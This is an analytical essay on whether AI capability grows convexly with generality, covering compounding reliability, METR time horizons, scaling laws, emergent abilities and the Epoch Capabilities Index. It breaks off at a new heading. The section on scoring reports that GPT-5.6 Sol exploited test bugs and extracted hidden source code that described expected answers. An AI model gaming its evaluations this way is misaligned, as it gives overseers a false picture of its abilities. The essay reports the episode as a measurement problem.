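Goldfeder and colleagues concede that a general system might match a specialist if it recovers specialisation internally, for example by sending different inputs to different parts of its network. Many language models already work this way. Nemotron-3-Ultra, for instance, has 550 billion parameters but uses only 55 billion at a time. If one system can contain many specialists, the argument is about how to organise a general system rather than whether to build one.

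Some researchers propose a different goal for the field, a system that can quickly learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and would measure progress by how fast it learns. But broad training helps speed up later learning, so this goal may well require considerable generality.

### The subtraction test

The subtraction test is a thought experiment that replaces a general system with a large collection of narrow ones that have the same abilities at the same level. Any value lost is the value of generality itself. If no value is lost, "generality" is only a name for a list of abilities.

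Performance on the listed tasks is the same by construction, but the resources needed might differ, as the example of 280 and 1,000 units shows. The size of the difference depends on how much the tasks overlap. If only 10 of each task's 100 units were shared, the general system would need 910 units, nearly as many as the collection. Users of the collection would also need some way to choose the right program for each request, and software that could do this reliably would have to understand a very wide range of requests. Work that needs several abilities at once would be harder still, because the programs would have to pass their results to one another.

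The greatest loss would probably be in tasks that nobody had thought to list. A defender of narrow systems can reply that adapting to new tasks is another ability that belongs on the list. That's logically fair, but the defender then concedes most of the dispute, because a collection that includes a program able to learn almost any new task already contains a general system, at least by Chollet's definition.

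How much this is worth depends on how many steps the learning continues. Compare 500 narrow programs with one system that has 50 skills, each of which lets it learn four new ones. If learning stops after one step, the system ends up with 250 skills, half as many as the collection. If every new skill lets it learn four more, it has 1,050 after two steps and 4,250 after three. These gains are convex only as long as each skill keeps leading to four new ones and the system learns them well. Related skills would soon overlap, and a skill can lose most of its strength in a single step, as it did when Kirsch and colleagues moved their networks from digits to colour photographs.

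## Tasks that need several abilities at once

Capability can grow faster than generality even if improving one ability doesn't improve the others, because many tasks fail unless every part succeeds. A program with one missing bracket doesn't run, and a bank transfer with one wrong digit can go to the wrong account. When an AI improves steadily at every part of such a task, its success rate on the whole task rises faster and faster.

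### All or nothing

Suppose a task has k parts, a system gets each part right with probability p, and success at one part has no effect on the others. The system then gets every part right with probability pᵏ. With ten parts, raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the success rate from 11% to 35%. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99, a slightly smaller step, increases the success rate to 90%.

The ten parts could be ten uses of one ability or ten different abilities, and breadth helps only with tasks that combine different abilities. Suppose there are ten abilities and one task for every possible set of three, which makes 120 tasks. A system with five of the abilities can do 10 tasks. With six it can do 20, and with seven, eight, nine and ten it can do 35, 56, 84 and 120. The sixth ability adds 10 tasks and the tenth adds 36, because each new ability combines with every pair of earlier ones. Capability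 here is a convex function of breadth. If there were no limit on the number of abilities, the number of tasks would keep growing roughly as the cube of the number of abilities, though many of the combinations might be useless.

Other tasks repeat similar steps. If a system completes each step with probability p, the task length it completes half the time is ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps. This is about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. The task lengths of the imaginary models A to E come from the same formula. When errors are rare, the length is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length.

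### Adding up a long list

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. For the length of task a model can complete to double each period, starting from one step, its accuracy per step only has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and then 96%.

To see how real models behave, the researchers designed a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. Each model received a dictionary that assigned each of several common five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. In every turn the researchers named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. If its accuracy on each turn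 had stayed at 99%, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

The models became less accurate as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and found that more errors in the history led to more mistakes at turn 100. Very large models handled a long history well if it was correct, but errors in it still made them less accurate. For these models the formula overestimated success, because one mistake made the next more likely. Qwen3 models trained to reason step by step had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong.

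Sinha and colleagues then gave reasoning models many words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors are independent, GPT-5 made roughly one per 10,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet one per 2,000. Their accuracies per step would be 99.99% and 99.95%, a tiny difference that made one list five times as long as the other. (A model could in theory add the numbers in parallel, so the sum is not necessarily a chain of 2,176 steps.)

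These are large gains from reliability, but they have little to do with generality. The models used the same two operations throughout, and a few lines of ordinary code would complete the task without errors.

### Task length in human time

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of much more varied tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that it measures length because AI agents, models that can run code and use other tools, seem to struggle more with long sequences of actions than with single steps.

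For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out a shell script from four file names, take seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers used the time they needed when they succeeded as the task's length. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times.

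For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted the curve

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

- t is the time the task takes a skilled human.
- h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time.
- β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours, though the agent may finish them in minutes. The human testers succeeded only about half the time at tasks of around an hour and a half, so the horizon doesn't mark the point where agents fall behind people.

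The table combines results from Kwa and colleagues, Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours |
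| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | At least 16 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, puts later growth at about tenfold a year (a doubling about every 110 days), compared with threefold a year before 2024.

The horizon rises more and more steeply with release date. In the step model, the error rate only has to halve at regular intervals to produce such a curve. Successive models also differed in ways other than breadth, so the series can't show how much the added breadth contributed.

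The recent figures are rough. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that METR introduced a larger suite in January 2026 because the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. But only five of the new suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. Lee reports that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and concludes that the apparent acceleration may be a statistical artefact. Another forum post, *How to game the METR plot*, counted only 14 tasks in the range it considered decisive, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon substantially.

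Scoring is also difficult. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the tests and, in one task, extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon was either 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored these attempts, and METR considered neither figure reliable.

It's also uncertain how well the horizons carry over to ordinary work. A computer scores every task in the original suite, whereas people may disagree about whether a real job has gone well. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, though they improved equally fast on both. The horizons also depend on whose time is measured. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it, and the agents' results matched the contractors' times.

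### A constant rate of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple explanation for METR's results. An agent might have the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human. This is the step model with minutes as steps. The agent's success rate would then decay exponentially with task length, with the 50% horizon as its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work would have only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

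If the hypothesis is right, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The table compares this prediction with METR's results on the original suite. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Ord, and those for o3 and GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) rounds Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon to 4 hours 50 minutes.

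| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

Claude Opus 4.5 did worse at short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict from its results on long ones. With a constant failure rate, its 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes instead of 27, and it would have succeeded at 94% of 27-minute tasks instead of 80%.

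One possible reason is that an agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it has worked on a task. An agent that has misinterpreted the task may fail early, so one that has lasted an hour is probably approaching it correctly. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant failure rate in February 2026, after another analyst fitted curves that allowed the rate to change and found that it declined for every model. Claude Opus 4.5 still puzzled him because its estimated decline was similar to that of other agents, but the gap between its two horizons was much larger.

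Yet the same gap can arise when the failure rate is constant within every task, if some tasks are harder per minute than others, as Ord had mentioned in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose that, at every length, an agent has a half-life of 20 hours on half of the tasks and 1 hour on the rest. Its overall 50% horizon is then 3 hours 14 minutes and its 80% horizon is 41 minutes, a ratio of 0.21. Hard tasks cause nearly all the failures at short lengths, and easy tasks account for most of the successes at three hours.

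The ratio also depends on the fitted curve. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, h and β, so better results on very long tasks can flatten it and lower the estimated 80% horizon, as METR (2026) acknowledges in a note on the method's limitations. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), METR's later estimates of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% and 80% horizons on the original suite were about 55 and 20 minutes, which raises the ratio from 0.25 to 0.36. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted the curve to METR's data slightly differently, and the slopes for o3 and GPT-5 imply ratios of 0.27 and 0.29. Claude Opus 4.5's ratio stayed below 0.25 in that analysis, so the gap between its two horizons is probably real, but the ratio of 0.09 may exaggerate it.

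The choice of curve matters even more at higher reliability. Ord notes that two curves that fit the data about equally well differ by a factor of 20 in their estimates of the 99% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99% figures because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. So nobody knows how long a task these agents can complete with the reliability that much useful work requires.

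### Failures that come together

Zhao shows that a curve of success against task length can't reveal whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work through a task. Repeated attempts at the same task give more information. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving each one-hour task, two attempts will both succeed 25% of the time. If it always solves half of the one-hour tasks and never solves the rest, both attempts will succeed 50% of the time.

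In the real data, an agent usually either always succeeds or always fails at a given task. Zhao reports a finding from Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, that an agent's attempts at a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. In Zhao's own analysis, no model showed clear evidence of a failure rate that falls during a task. Results for the five leading models on the original suite counted against even a constant rate, but on the newer suite this evidence disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The analysis also depends on assumptions that can't be checked with METR's data, such as that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

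METR's results are therefore good evidence against a single failure rate for all tasks, and weak evidence about what happens inside one.

Correlated failures make the gains from pᵏ less steep. Suppose a system gets 90% of the parts right on average in ten-part tasks. If every part has the same independent chance of failing, the system completes 35% of the tasks. If it gets every part right in half of the tasks and only 80% of the parts right in the other half, it completes 55%. At the extreme, where it gets either all ten parts of a task right or all ten wrong, it completes 90%, and the success rate rises in a straight line with p. The curve is therefore convex only if failures are at least partly independent, and the agreement between METR's repeated attempts suggests that failures are less independent than the simple model assumes.

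### Catching mistakes

Agents can also correct some of their own mistakes, which the step model does not account for. Kwa and colleagues examined failed attempts by two models. GPT-4 kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of its 31 failures. The later o1 did so in 2 of 32, although it gave up too early in 16. METR's horizons already include such recoveries, since METR scores only the result.

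Humans may be better than AI at keeping a long task on track. On METR's tasks, their success rate was about 50% for tasks lasting an hour and a half and still above 20% for tasks lasting 12 hours. If their failure rate had been constant over time, only 0.4% would have succeeded at 12 hours. Ord cautions that the slower decline could also come from combining results from people of different ability.

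Error correction raises p, the chance of getting each step right, but the length of task an agent can complete is still convex in p. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right and catches and repairs half of its errors. Its effective accuracy is 99.5%, and the longest task it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to 138. If it catches and repairs 90% of its errors, that length rises to 693 steps. Learning to catch the last few errors therefore adds far more length than learning to catch the first few.

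But *The Ineliminable Anchor* points out that asking a model to reconsider can also make it change correct answers to wrong ones. If the agent that catches 90% of its errors also turns 1% of its correct steps into wrong ones, it completes only about 63 steps, fewer than it would without checking. Sinha and colleagues found that telling models to verify their own answers did not fully stop earlier errors from causing later ones.

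### Speeding up a whole job

Jobs that people share with machines are a second source of convex gains. An AI system's task coverage, f, is the share of a job's human working time that it can take over. If the system does that share instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, the job takes 1 − f of its original time and speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f). Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers that divide work among several processors.

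If the system works s times as fast as people rather than instantly, the speed-up is 1/(1 − f + f/s). The table shows both cases for a job that takes people 100 hours.

| Task coverage | Hours left for people | Speed-up, instant system | Speed-up, system ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 20 | 5 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 | 9.2 |
| 100% | 0 | No limit | 10 |

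With an instant system, going from 90% to 99% coverage increases the speed-up more than all the earlier progress combined. The gain is much smaller if the system takes even a tenth of the time people would, which weakens the case for expecting a sudden change as AI approaches full coverage. The last column also applies to an instant system whose work takes people a tenth of the original time to check. According to METR's note on limitations, converting horizons into speed-ups first requires measuring how long people spend writing instructions, waiting and checking, which takes detailed records such as screen recordings. When the job is AI research, a speed-up could also hasten later speed-ups.

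The table gives the speed-up for each level of coverage, but the last few per cent of coverage may be much harder to reach than the first. Amdahl's law holds however much effort coverage takes, so it does not determine how the speed-up grows with effort. If each halving of the remaining human work takes developers the same effort, the speed-up doubles with every unit of effort. If each halving takes twice as much effort as the one before, speed-ups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 require 1, 3, 7 and 15 units in total, so the speed-up grows linearly with effort. If each takes four times as much as the one before, the same speed-ups require 1, 5, 21 and 85 units, and returns diminish.

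There is some evidence that the hard work is left until last. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a comparison in which people and AI agents tried to shorten the training time of a small language model. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The agents had budgets of up to $10,000 each, but even the best were cheaper than people only for about the first $3,300 of spending. METR stresses that the human figure is very uncertain, and the agents started from a version that volunteers had already improved 33-fold.

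In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities continued to improve exponentially but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. If a job is mostly coding with a little judgment, coverage could rise quickly and then stall at the point where the formula predicts the largest gains.

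### When people supply the missing part

Both models also assume that people leave the work as it is while they wait for AI to improve. In practice, people can use a system for the parts it does well and do the rest themselves. In the example of 120 tasks, if a person can supply one missing ability per task, a system with five abilities can contribute to 60 completed tasks instead of 10. With six, seven, eight and nine abilities, it can contribute to 80, 98, 112 and 120. Each new ability adds less than the one before, from 20 tasks down to 8, so human help makes the curve concave over this range instead of convex.

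AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers a similar argument for sudden jumps. A self-driving car must reach a minimum standard in every part of driving before it can replace a driver. By then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety might improve abruptly when such cars become common. AI Impacts replies that new technology usually helps people before it replaces them. Drivers already navigate by computer, for example, so that benefit arrived before self-driving cars became common. But this reply doesn't apply to every advantage a computer has, since drivers can't use its speed while steering themselves.

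Developers' spending can also smooth a jump. AI Impacts argues that if crossing some threshold would make a system a hundred times more valuable, developers will spend far more to cross it early, and the higher cost will offset much of the gain. This argument, which AI Impacts admits is theoretical, addresses only sudden jumps. The value of AI could still follow a convex curve without one.

### Gains in output and gains in ability

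Scoring each part of the ten-part task separately would show a rise from 80% to 99%. The steeper rise from 11% to 90% comes from giving credit only when all ten parts are correct. Some researchers partly attribute emergent abilities, which are near zero in smaller models and appear abruptly in larger ones, to this kind of scoring.

All-or-nothing scoring often suits customers, who may have no use for a program that is only nine-tenths finished. But a system's score could rise from 11% to 90% without the system doing any single part better than a person does. Once it completes every task, further reliability brings no benefit on tasks of that length.

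The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect scale of ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult METR's tasks were for 26 AI models without assuming that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. They found that difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the tenfold rise between GPT-4 and o1 falls between 2 and 30 minutes, so it probably overstates how much the models' ability improved.

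## What scaling has bought

The models in METR's series became more reliable, but their developers also put far more data and computing power into each new one. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size and to the data and computing power used to train it. They have predicted error well over the ranges tested.

### Error as a formula

The form most researchers use comes from DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

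L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, or error. For each token of text, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 2.3 means that the right token typically had a probability of about 10%.
- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss of a perfect predictor. It is above zero because nobody can be sure how a sentence will continue. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) calls this part the irreducible loss.
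- A/N^α is the extra error that comes from having a limited network, and B/D^β the extra error from having limited data. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to their experiments.

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that E is 1.5, each of the other terms starts at 0.4, and both exponents are 0.3. A network with ten times as many parameters has half the parameter term, because 10^−0.3 is about 0.5, so the loss falls from 2.3 to 2.1. Enlarging the network without adding data can't bring the loss below 1.9. With repeated tenfold increases in both parameters and data, the loss falls to 1.9, then 1.7, then 1.6. Each step multiplies training compute, which is roughly 6 × N × D, by a hundred and lowers the loss by half as much as the step before.

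An earlier law had no constant term, so a tenfold increase always removed the same percentage of the loss. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) gives the law's exponents as 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. Ten times as many parameters would cut the loss by 16%, ten times as much data by 20%, and ten times as much compute by 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, also derived a slightly higher exponent for compute, 0.052, which still gives a cut of about 11% for ten times as much compute.

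Scaling brings steeply diminishing returns when measured by error. This seems to conflict with the experience of people who used both GPT-2 and GPT-4 and found that GPT-4 could do many things GPT-2 couldn't do at all.

### How a small fall in error can bring many abilities

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so an ability that matters for only a few tokens hardly affects it. If one token in 100,000 is the answer to a multiplication problem, a model that learns to multiply perfectly might reduce its loss by a few hundred-thousandths. Anyone who asked the model to multiply would notice the improvement immediately, even though the drop in loss would be too small to see on a graph.

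A toy model shows what this could mean for breadth. Suppose that text draws on many separate skills, that the avoidable error from lacking the k-th most common skill is proportional to 1/k², and that models learn the common skills first. A model with the 10 most common skills has 5.8% of the avoidable error left. Learning the next 10 skills lowers this to 3.0%, and learning the 20 after that lowers it to 1.5%. As the remaining skills get rarer, a model must learn more of them to reduce its error by the same amount.

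So the number of skills is a convex function of the reduction in error, but a concave function of compute. If avoidable error halves with every hundredfold increase in compute, as in the example above, the number of skills only doubles. The toy model also assumes that skills are separate and that one formula describes how common they are. Nobody has a complete list of the skills in real text to check these assumptions against.

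### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if models perform no better than chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), their examples include multi-step reasoning, translation from a few examples and specialised coding tasks. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) stresses that developers can't foresee such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

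Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that these jumps might be an artifact of scoring. Many tests give credit only for a fully correct answer, so steady improvement on each part appears as a sudden rise in the score, as in the ten-part task. When researchers instead measure the probability a model assigns to each correct token, the same models improve smoothly and predictably with scale.

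Short tests make this worse. A model that solves one problem in a thousand has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 problems. A model ten times as good will usually solve at least one. On a graph, the ability appears to begin somewhere between the two models, though the first already had some of it.

This explanation doesn't cover every case. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, took models at many stages of training and tested them on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval. They scored the answers in three ways:

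- by accuracy, where each answer is right or wrong
- by the probability the model gave to the correct option
- by the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options.

On a question with four options, a model that gives each a probability of 25% gets a Brier score of 0.75, and a perfect model gets 0. A model that gives 40% to the right option and 20% to each of the others gets 0.48, so the score reflects partial progress that accuracy might miss. Yet performance on all three measures began to improve only after the loss fell below a certain level.

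Du and colleagues therefore propose defining emergent abilities by loss instead of size. Under their definition, an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it but models with lower loss have it, so a small model trained on plenty of text can have an emergent ability that a larger but undertrained model lacks.

Their result refutes the claim that smoother scoring removes every jump, at least on these two exams, but it doesn't show that the underlying knowledge arrived suddenly. To do well on a multiple-choice exam, a model has to know the subject and understand that it should choose among the listed options. If it learned to choose among the options late, its knowledge could have grown steadily for a long time without affecting its score.

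Another reply, described in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), comes from Sheng Lu and colleagues, who attribute supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning from examples. If they are right, some of the abilities on Wei's list are uses of one general skill. That would be a large gain from generality, but a model acquires a general skill of this kind only once, as the small networks did when they passed their task-diversity thresholds.

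The 2025 survey of emergent abilities leaves open whether an ability should count as emergent if a finer measure shows it growing continuously. I think the answer depends on what the measure is for. Someone deciding whether to use a model needs to know how often it gets the whole answer right, while someone forecasting the next model should use the smoothest measure available. The dispute matters less to the convexity premise than its prominence suggests. A jump is not a convex curve, and if a thousand abilities each jump at a different scale, their total can rise in a straight line.

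According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), models trained with similar amounts of compute differ substantially in reasoning, following instructions and answering specialist questions, because developers choose different data and post-training methods. One model's score on one test is therefore a poor guide to the general effect of scaling.

### An index of many benchmarks

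The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best-known attempt to measure progress across many tests over several years. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes it, needed a way to compare models that had never taken the same test, because easy benchmarks can't distinguish between strong models and hard ones can't distinguish between weak models.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by giving each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, with

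score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 1, a hard one has difficulty 3, and both have slope 2. Models with capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 score 50%, 88% and 98% on the easy benchmark, and 2%, 12% and 50% on the hard one. The easy benchmark mainly separates the first two models, and the hard one mainly the last two. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores at once, so two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared through other models that took both benchmarks.

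Ho and colleagues estimated the capability of 179 models from 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks, without using the models' release dates or the compute used to train them. Even so, the capability of the best models rose roughly in a straight line over time. The published index now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a newer version of the calculation that also estimates each score's uncertainty.

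The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so Epoch AI sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The table shows some of the models that led the index when they came out. The scores are from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, except GPT-6 Astra's, which is from Epoch AI's *Data Insights* later that month.

| Model | Release | ECI |
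|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 |

The best score hardly changed in the year after GPT-4. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, it has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with a trend of 6 points a year for models without such reasoning.

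### One bend or a continuing curve?

A trend that speeds up once and then continues in a straight line has different implications from one that keeps speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible shapes, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that would reach infinity on a definite date. The study fitted each shape to the earlier data and checked how well that shape predicted the capabilities of later models.

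The study found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, and an index of mathematics tests. Two separate straight lines fit the data best overall, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But several steadily accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so this test can't rule them out.

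The later data fit a straight line. Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models, based on releases up to June 2026, gave 165.3 for 3 September, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 166. (The comparison is only good to about a point, because scores shift whenever Epoch AI recalculates the index.)

The date of the acceleration is less certain than its existence. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. Ho and colleagues found an acceleration in the same month, but their method also detected one 38% of the time, on average, in artificial data that had none.

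The fourth measure in Epoch AI's comparison, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models had only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers hadn't trained them for. The data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could have missed an acceleration. Still, the three measures that did accelerate are weighted heavily towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest. This suggests that a better training method for checkable tasks caused much of the acceleration. If so, the acceleration is weak evidence that breadth itself brings growing gains.

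### What a tenfold increase buys

The returns to scaling are hard to judge from progress over time without knowing how fast the inputs grew. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on compute 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. An algorithm that needs a third of the compute for the same result has the same effect as three times the hardware, so they multiply the three factors to get the yearly growth in effective compute. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10 and describe as conservative and very uncertain.

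At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year is also a gain of 14 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. If a model with 136 points took 1 unit of effective compute, one with 150 would take 10 units and one with 164 would take 100. The first 14-point gain would require 9 more units, and the second would require another 90.

Other estimates of the inputs change the figure but not this pattern. Ho and colleagues put algorithmic progress at about sixfold a year, though their results ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold. Using sixfold instead of threefold gives about 10 points per tenfold increase. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If training compute grew only that fast, and algorithms improved threefold a year, the figure would be 16 points.

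Gains per tenfold increase in effective compute look constant within the periods before and after reasoning models, but not across them. If effective compute also grew tenfold a year before reasoning models, each tenfold increase in that period brought 6 points, less than half the later gain. Reasoning may itself have been a large gain in algorithmic efficiency that a ten-year average of threefold a year doesn't capture. Effective compute would then have grown faster after 2024, and the gain per tenfold increase might not have changed.

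This flexibility weakens the whole comparison. Ho and colleagues infer algorithmic progress from improvements in capability that extra training compute doesn't explain. They assume that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of capability, so an estimate of effective compute made this way can't be evidence that the gain per tenfold increase is constant.

Comparing models that share data and algorithms but differ in size avoids the problem. Ho and colleagues did this for three generations of Meta's Llama models. Converted to the ECI's units, the gains they found average about 9 points per tenfold increase in training compute. The first two generations gained 10 or 11 points and Llama 3.1 gained fewer than 7, a difference that Ho and colleagues could not explain.

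Within Llama 3.1, the gains appear to shrink as the models get larger. In Epoch AI's data, the 8-billion-parameter version scores 115.4, the 70-billion version 125.5, and the 405-billion version 129.0. The gain per tenfold increase in size is about 11 points for the first step and fewer than 5 for the second. The scores are uncertain, especially for the smallest model, whose 90% interval runs from 104 to 121. But they are a reason not to assume even a constant gain per tenfold increase, which is a much weaker pattern than convexity.

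### The index's own scale

All of these comparisons assume that the step from 130 to 140 is as large as the step from 150 to 160. The formula behind the index guarantees this only in the sense that, on any given benchmark, each extra point of capability adds the same amount to the log-odds of the model's score. The imaginary models A to E improved steadily on this log-odds scale, though their task lengths rose more and more steeply.

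*General capability*, a forum post on the lack of a good vertical axis for graphs of AI progress, compares the ECI to IQ. The gap between IQs of 85 and 100 need not represent the same increase in intelligence as the gap between 115 and 130. Equal gaps on the ECI likewise need not represent equal increases in capability, because their size depends on the index's modelling assumptions.

Ho and colleagues also converted their capability scores into METR's time horizons, using the formula

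time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The formula explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Each tenfold increase in training compute raises C by about 0.39, which makes the horizon about 4.2 times as long. Doubling the compute would lengthen it by about 54%. Even measured by task length, larger training runs with the same algorithms bring gains that are less than proportional to the added compute.

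Genewein and colleagues describe two possibilities for how capability will grow with effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as added computing power. If capability rises by a fixed amount each time effective compute multiplies by a given factor, progress will be slow. If capability grows in proportion to effective compute, it will grow exponentially. The ECI fits the first description. But the same index, converted into time horizons, grew about 7.6-fold a year over the whole period that Ho and colleagues studied and nearly 13-fold a year after April 2024. Effective compute grew an estimated tenfold a year, which is between those rates, so the converted index fits the second description fairly well. Whether progress looks slow or exponential depends partly on which scale better reflects what people want from AI.

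Scores on the index also depend on which benchmarks it includes. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice, though no model had changed. They also think their selection is probably biased towards fields such as mathematics and reasoning. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score. It scored 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics version of the index. On the software engineering version, it scored 164, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1.

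### A steep climb on unfamiliar games

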